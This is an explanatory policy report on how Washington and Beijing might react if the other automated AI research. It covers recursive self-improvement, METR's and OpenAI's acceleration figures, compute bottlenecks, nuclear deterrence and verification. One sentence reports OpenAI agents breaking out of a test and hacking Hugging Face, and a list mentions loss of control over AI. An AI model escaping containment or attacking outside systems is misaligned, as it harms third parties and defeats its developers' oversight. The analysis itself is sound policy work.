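# How the United States and China might respond if the other automates AI research, and how the response could escalate

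## What recursive self-improvement is, and where the two countries stand

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems carry out the research that produces their more capable successors, so each advance helps produce the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965 and called the runaway version an "intelligence explosion". It remained a thought experiment for decades. In 2026 the leading American AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI now does, and Chinese companies talked openly about using AI this way too. Governments care because of the argument, summarized in Chow (2026), *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that the first country or company to achieve recursive self-improvement would leave its competitors behind permanently. Experts dispute this, but believing it is enough to give a rival reason to be nervous.

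*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process that can involve a whole research organisation, including AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. It does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. For example, an AI agent might find a cheaper way to train models, and the company might use the saving to train a better agent, which finds the next saving sooner. If the better agent did not speed up the search, the company would have a better product, but the process would not be recursive.

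AI-assisted research is broader and more ordinary than recursive self-improvement. Engineers already use AI to write software, speed up the code that runs on chips and manage experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that this ordinary assistance makes the products more efficient, but not the research process that produces them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar distinction, made by Yampolskiy in 2015, between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which improves the ability to improve. That paper judged that no deployed system had convincingly achieved the strong kind. Even strong self-improvement could stall unless each gain in research ability produces enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. *Recursive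 Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this balance as the real threshold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them, which is roughly how Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the word. Neither has to arrive at the same time as automated AI research. A system might do most of an AI laboratory's work and still be poor at much else, and a self-improvement loop might start and then stall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that it could stall because testing methods may not keep up and because nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will. So a government that learns its rival has automated AI research cannot conclude that the rival has superintelligence or will get it.

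### Five levels and no finish line

In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok), Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a road map called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five stages. In the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures designed by human engineers. Then it starts choosing how to upgrade itself. In the later stages it works out what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts after release. In the last it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the task at hand and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

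The paper that sets out the scale gives no timetable and predicts that the pace will differ by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and a much harder one in robotics and scientific discovery. A laboratory could therefore rank high on the scale in one field and low in another. The lower levels are also easier to reach than the title suggests. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its own system at the first three levels, although that system's improvement loop changes something outside the AI model and leaves the model itself unchanged. A president would therefore learn very little from an intelligence report that a rival had "reached level three."

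Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the road map describes a gradual handover, and that there may never be an obvious last model that humans built. Peter Bentley of University College London called the whole prospect nonsense, arguing that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection is strong against the top of the scale but much weaker against partial automation with people still in charge, which requires neither ability and which American companies now report.

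*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a separate scale from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It starts with people writing all the code (before 2023), then moves through chatbots that help, agents that code alone and agents that delegate to other agents, and ends with agents that design and train their successors. A laboratory would move between these steps gradually, with no clear date for each change. This complicates planning a response, because a threat to act once the other side "achieves" recursive self-improvement requires agreement on what counts as achieving it.

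### The American laboratories

The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, an independent research organisation that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate was a twofold speed-up, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the chips and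 data centres behind a model) as the cause. Human researchers still control the work.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index. The blogger Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the steeper line may partly show Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail on the original index.

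Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. This evidence comes from informal polls and interviews. The gap between twelve and two means that people overrate the help they get, that the work AI does not speed up now limits the overall pace, or both. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that human review of code had become its new bottleneck, according to The Decoder, but METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration.

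Anthropic's safety documents were more cautious than METR. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR replied in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold already, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in a filing ahead of a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks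 Anthropic has met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. People this close to the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold, so an analyst in Beijing can hardly be sure.

OpenAI's figures are all self-reported. On 6 September 2026, the company claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful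 four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI reported in its 18 November follow-up to *Research acceleration* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may simply have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

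Where the ideas came from may be more telling. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, the researchers responsible for pre-training (the first phase of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released that meets the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework.

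Der Spiegel (2026) quotes an expert named Yang, who sets a stricter test. He argues that a truly self-improving system, told only to develop a superintelligence, would break that goal into tasks and carry them out. Today's models cannot do this, and people still have to check their code. Anthropic and OpenAI report heavy automation under human direction, which has probably sped up work at Anthropic, but neither claims to have a system that passes the test.

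### China, and the size of the gap

Chinese companies have announced similar aims. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, said on 13 September 2026 that it planned to spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising on both its next generation of models and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax said earlier in the year that its 2.7 model could run training experiments and use the experience in its own learning. Chow reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which also gives jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AGI but take superintelligence less seriously.

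Most estimates put Chinese AI companies months behind American ones. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA in September that American firms still appeared several months ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, draws the same conclusion from a year of general benchmarks. But Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The rankings of Kimi K3, reported in the same article, support both views. The model, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September.

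The disagreement comes partly from how models are compared. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a ranking based on human votes between pairs of answers gave Anthropic 1,503 points in March 2026, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 54-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time, a difference most users would barely notice. But votes on chat answers are a poor guide to whether a model can do AI research, and public rankings cover only publicly available models, while the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased. A Chinese laboratory that matched the best public version of Claude could still be behind what Anthropic's own researchers use, although Chinese companies may be withholding models as well.

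The compute gap looks harder to close. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory, where it remains far behind. Grunewald says that Chinese researchers get a great deal out of scarce hardware but are still constrained by it. The shortage matters more for automated research than for most uses of AI, because agents consume compute all day. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and although automation might in time make up for a lack of people, it would do so by using more chips.

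### Who gets there first, and who decides what to do about it

On this evidence, an American laboratory is more likely than a Chinese one to automate AI research first, which would leave Beijing to decide how to respond. But a Chinese laboratory could plausibly be first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their present lead. Chinese laboratories could also pull ahead if they discovered how to get much more computing out of their scarce chips.

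In both countries, a company would probably automate AI research before the government did. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most advanced so far, and the Chinese contenders are also mostly companies, though a state-backed laboratory helped write the road map. A government might therefore find out late what a firm in its own country had done. The firm might not know everything either. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, another company, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The rival government may not believe that a company acted without state backing.

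The decision in Washington would rest with the president, currently Donald Trump, who commands the armed forces and must approve covert action. The National Security Council coordinates the departments for him, and the Commerce Department administers most controls on chip exports. The decision in Beijing would rest with Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. The Ministry of State Security, under Chen Yixin, handles much of China's foreign intelligence.

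The gravest option open to either leader is an attack. Strategists distinguish preventive attacks, which use force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, from preemptive attacks, which strike first because the rival seems about to strike. Wrecking a data centre because the AI inside might one day make its owner dominant would be preventive. It would be preemptive only if the attacker believed the rival was about to attack.

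## Whether automated research would give a decisive lead

A government is most likely to take great risks to stop a rival's AI project if it thinks the project will leave it helpless. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state holding it. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. His predictions included robot armies, hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, and impenetrable missile defences. He also expected the leaders' economies to be far ahead of everyone else's within ten years.

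That prediction depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Automating AI research makes the leader's progress much faster.
2. The gap then grows faster than the rival can close it.
3. The leader can turn the gap into power that the rival cannot resist.

The argument for a decisive lead assumes that automation would speed up a laboratory's research, that the laboratory would stay ahead of its rivals, and that its country could use that lead to gain a decisive advantage. A laboratory could speed up and still lose its lead, or stay years ahead while its country found little use for it.

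### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback loop between better algorithms and more capable models must be to make acceleration self-sustaining. By that they mean that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training chips. If the loop is weaker, progress slows unless a company keeps adding people and hardware.

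The main obstacle to the loop is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. So even if AI did all the research, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

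- The return to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
- The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. They set this at 6.5, which works out at about four and a half index points for every doubling of efficiency.
- The extra research effort that each additional index point brings. They have almost no direct evidence for this one.

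The two known quantities multiply to 6.5, so the unknown one has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep up the pace, so each new point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

So far, each point seems to have raised engineers' productivity by about 9%, rather than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated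 their gains, so the true figure may be lower than 9%.

They conclude, from a calculation they acknowledge is rough, that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way in September 2026. The return per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The last few of the 16 points could therefore have been close to the threshold even though the average was below it. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before does not establish whether the acceleration was self-sustaining, because a company can double its speed without having a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating on fixed inputs.

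A rival government might not care much whether automated research led to an intelligence explosion or only a steady speedup. A leading country that worked at twice its old speed for several years would still extend its lead considerably.

### The compute bottleneck

The most common argument against expecting a runaway acceleration is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A laboratory that gained a million automated researchers would still have the same data centres, and most of the researchers might be left waiting for computing time.

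Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then estimated an elasticity of substitution from how the companies changed their mix of chips and people as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. If the elasticity is above one, a company can work around a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below one, a shortage of chips limits progress, and an intelligence explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

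Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers. When they treated all research computing alike, the elasticity was 2.58, easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion. But experiments get bigger as models do, because researchers have to test some ideas at close to full size. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

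Neither number deserves much weight. The study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, a serious problem when estimating how much those experiments matter. They warn that the assumption could make the result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, almost the reverse of the assumption. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

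People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves out the limits on training and experiments. Even in this simpler model, research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

AI will also help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. A rival could easily mistake a growth spurt for the start of an explosion.

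If large experiments are the main constraint on progress, a Chinese laboratory that automated its research first would probably speed up less than an American one, because it would have fewer chips for testing its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that, in the extreme case, better algorithms might bring no benefit until a company had enough chips to use them. In this respect, Beijing has more to fear from an American lead than Washington has from a Chinese one. But American companies also face obstacles to expanding their computing capacity, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

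### How quickly the gap would grow

Even a modest speed-up can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the rival starts four months behind, which fits the view that Chinese companies trail by several months, and the leader then works at four times the old speed for a year. Measured at the old speed, the leader makes 48 months of progress while the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from 4 months to 40.

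If the leader works at only 1.5 times the old speed, it makes 18 months of progress in a year and the gap grows to 10 months. The gap also depends on how much of the speed-up the rival gets. If the leader works at four times the old speed and the rival gets half of the increase, the rival works at 2.5 times the old speed, makes 30 months of progress and ends the year 22 months behind.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap after one year |
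|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | unchanged | 10 months |
| 2 times | unchanged | 16 months |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 22 months |
| 4 times | unchanged | 40 months |

METR's central estimate for Anthropic matches the second row. Its range of 1.3 to 3 implies a gap of about 8 to 28 months, so a rival cannot tell from the best available evidence whether it faces a minor problem or an emergency.

If a rival 40 months behind at the old speed of research also automated its research and became four times as fast, it would reach the leader's present position in ten months, although the leader would have moved on by then. How long the leader is the only one with automated research matters most, because each month alone at four times the old speed adds three months to the gap.

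The arithmetic assumes that each side's speed stays constant, which is unlikely. If the feedback loop strengthens, the lead will grow faster. If ideas get harder to find, the leader will slow down first, while the rival is still working on easier problems that it knows can be solved. The rival may also copy or steal some of the leader's work.

Economists have a similar dispute. Some expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, so that latecomers eventually catch up, while others think an early lead could last this time. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models a leader and a follower whose AI technology, use of AI and stock of hardware all affect one another. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of different values. In some, the follower caught up because investment adjusted slowly enough and technology spread. In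 others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance.

An intelligence explosion could produce that dominance, but so could more ordinary processes. A country that used AI widely could learn from using it, spend the profits on more hardware, and build a growing lead without any recursive self-improvement. The model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. The simulations therefore show that lasting dominance is possible under generous assumptions, but they are little help in estimating how likely it is.

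Sytsma also found that the follower gained much more from acting while the gap was small. Once an intelligence explosion was under way, intervention generally had little effect. A worried government therefore has a reason to act before it has good evidence, because the best moment to act may have passed by the time that evidence arrives.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, even a lead of several years over either of them would be decisive only if it could overcome those weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. He gives his reasons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

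A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was generally impossible before these weapons existed. A bigger army or economy therefore no longer gives a state reliable control over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States, for all its wealth, has not persuaded the Kim government to give them up. Such a state's protection comes from its second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

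To get around this, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed the other side or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, however intelligent the AI is.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work as intended, and the attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand. Even excellent AI simulations would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. The attacker would therefore not know its odds of success, and the defender could lower them with decoys.

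A cyberattack would avoid some of these problems, but the defender can keep its nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks (air-gapped) and use codes printed on paper. Even if the attacker got through, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back.

A perfect defence looks harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm tracking computers. Even a flawless missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

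Fearon says an AI could defeat all these precautions if it could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, but he considers control over people's minds on that scale fanciful. He also complains that useful policy discussion is impossible if one may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow. This complaint is fair, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon's case is strongest against specific weapons that people have proposed, and it weakens as the AI's imagined abilities become less familiar.

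A nuclear state can deter an invasion of its own territory because everyone believes it would take terrible risks to prevent one, but the same threat is less believable over places that matter less to it. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take such places, for example if better targeting helped China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI that could never bring down the American or Chinese government might still decide who controls Taiwan, which matters a great deal to both.

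### The argument that AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed case on the other side. It argues that nuclear forces have survived mainly because finding and stopping them costs too much, and that AI could lower that cost.

His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. But if AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage, and a country with an AI lead could afford to build interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles.

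Pimpale thinks such a country could pursue several huge projects at once by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites could search for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. The same radar satellites could locate mobile launchers on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

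The cost estimate is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, citing the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Production takes between 31% and 51% of their spending, and the rest goes on research, development and overheads. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to take over much of production. Pimpale does give reasons to expect some savings there. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 when its parts may cost only a few thousand, and military suppliers also have to pay for a lot of paperwork. But these examples are not enough to support a tenfold cut.

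Cheaper hardware would weaken some of Fearon's objections. An attacker with plenty of cheap missiles could afford to hit decoys along with real targets. It could also practise following real submarines for years in peacetime and learn how often it lost them, which would reduce the testing problem. But it could not rehearse destroying all of them within minutes, and by Pimpale's own account a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. Satellites and interceptors would also do little about a bomb already hidden in a harbour.

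The defender would also have time to respond, since nobody can build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors quickly. It could expand its arsenal, but it might bankrupt itself trying to keep up with a rival whose costs were much lower. It could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign one that helped only the defender. Or it could try to sabotage the leader's AI programme, which Pimpale says would work only if done early.

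Beijing has more reason than Washington to take this seriously. China has a smaller nuclear force, and the United States is already pursuing a missile shield called Golden Dome and a radar satellite constellation, with a first launch due in 2028. A Chinese lead would pose a somewhat different threat, because the United States has no mobile launchers on land and would be seriously vulnerable if China learned to track its submarines.

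Other proposed weapons add less than they seem to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a worry that AI could favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons. Such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but the United States and China can already do that to each other, and the new weapons would not stop the country under attack from destroying the attacker's cities in return.

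An AI lead seems unlikely to give either country a first strike that a sane leader would rely on. But it could plausibly make the other side's nuclear forces less secure, which would be dangerous even if the country in the lead never intended to attack.

### Turning capability into power

A lead might still matter enormously without disarming anyone. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

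- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the AI no longer does what its owners want
- political effects that follow from the other changes

None of these happens just because a laboratory has built the technology. CNAS argues that the AI has to be able to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that sometimes it may not translate into power at all. A country that wins the race could even end up weaker if it loses control of its AI.

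The economic route probably has the most potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that a burst of new technology would lead to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained expansion of industry. But new technology outside computing needs laboratories and materials as well as ideas. The paper estimates how much thinking contributes to research from labour's share of American research and development spending, which is about 70%. By its formula, ten times as much thinking with the same laboratories would still produce about five times as much research effort, before allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.

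If an AI designed a brilliant swarm of drones, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to buy the drones, train people to use them and change their plans. Fearon points out that this involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things and do not tell each other everything they know. Intelligence is of limited help with those problems.

AI might also get much better at improving AI without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, because software and mathematics give quick, clear feedback on answers. A country could then have extremely capable AI researchers without being any better at building ships. The strongest counterargument is that a system built to do well on narrow tests might discover a way to learn from very little data, and progress could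 then spread quickly to work without such clear feedback.

Some technological leads have led to domination. OpenAI's *International Security* mentions steamships and quinine, which helped European armies reach places that had been safe from them. But the people those armies attacked could not threaten to destroy London or Paris, so the comparison fits weak states today better than it fits China or the United States. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a weapon that overwhelms every enemy system, but warns that comparisons with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly it would take effect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even with "wonder weapons," a powerful state would face important limits on its ability to turn military strength into the political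 results it wants.

### Acting on a false belief

The evidence so far suggests that automating research would probably speed up the leader's AI progress, but it is unclear whether the gap would become very large. The evidence also suggests that even a large gap would be hard to turn into control over a nuclear rival. A government could still act without accepting these conclusions.

Karl Mueller argues in his contribution to the RAND collection that how fast a state approaches AGI, and what AGI would actually do for it, matter less for deterrence than what leaders believe and expect. Leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to become unbeatable have the same motive to attack as leaders who are right. They also think they have less to lose by attacking, because they compare the consequences with the disaster they expect if they do nothing. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous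 war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race could feel similarly.

Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, hoping to make better use of it later, or might doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. Peace could be more likely to hold if the rival believes the leader's advantage is temporary rather than permanent, whether or not that belief is correct.

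Such mistakes are easy to make with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, and the tests that measure it are often unreliable. Two governments could look at the same progress and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

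The effects could begin long before anyone had built a new weapon. Pimpale expects that if major powers believed AI might undermine their nuclear forces, they would have reason to build more warheads, give themselves less time to decide whether an attack was real, and target the AI and chip industries that their rivals depend on. Each of these steps would look threatening to the other side. This could happen even if Fearon is completely right about the technology.

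People who write about AI may be making the problem worse. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the winner's period of monopoly is now "near infinity" and that losing would be fatal, so each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other does. The piece is a warning against racing, but anyone who accepts its premise has a reason to race, or to attack. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI when its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to make the technology sound as powerful as possible to investors. Analysts in Beijing can presumably read those claims.

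## What each government could observe, and what it could signal

Before a government decides how to respond to a rival's AI research, it has to find out how far that research has advanced. No single source is likely to be conclusive, so intelligence agencies would have to combine evidence about chips, buildings and electricity use with company reports, intercepted messages and informers' accounts. Any of this evidence could raise a false alarm or fail to reveal a real emergency.

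### Chips, buildings and power

Hardware is the easiest part to watch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find a hidden data centre, including satellite and infrared images, news reports or social media posts about construction, and the records of companies that supply the parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds surveillance of power supplies. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common reference point for AI computing, draw about 130 megawatts. By one 2023 estimate, only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a government looking for a site of that size would have fairly few to check.

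A state that wanted to hide a data center could power it without the public grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train large models underwater, though the constant repairs that training needs would make this extremely difficult. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

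The supply of chips limits how much a state could hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. The paper describes hiding a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s as difficult but does not rule it out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring computing and that the Commerce Department track who buys American chips.

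All of this measures capacity, and a data centre in which AI agents do research looks the same from orbit as one that answers customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and Washington wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead in AI. It is equally possible for a government to miss a real advance, because a laboratory could automate its research in data centres it already owned, without constructing a new building.

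### Evidence from the laboratories

Companies hold the most useful figures on automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says leading laboratories are best placed to notice automation early, because they can track how many experiments agents run, what share of code agents write, and what kinds of problems researchers hand over to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds staff numbers and how a company divides its computing between uses. It suggests governments set up confidential reporting for some of these figures.

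A rival government would not receive those reports, and even the laboratory's own government currently knows little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the available measures as lagging proxies, so they may change only after the research has. It also raises the question of what value would indicate too much risk. A foreign government would have the same difficulty deciding which value to treat as an emergency.

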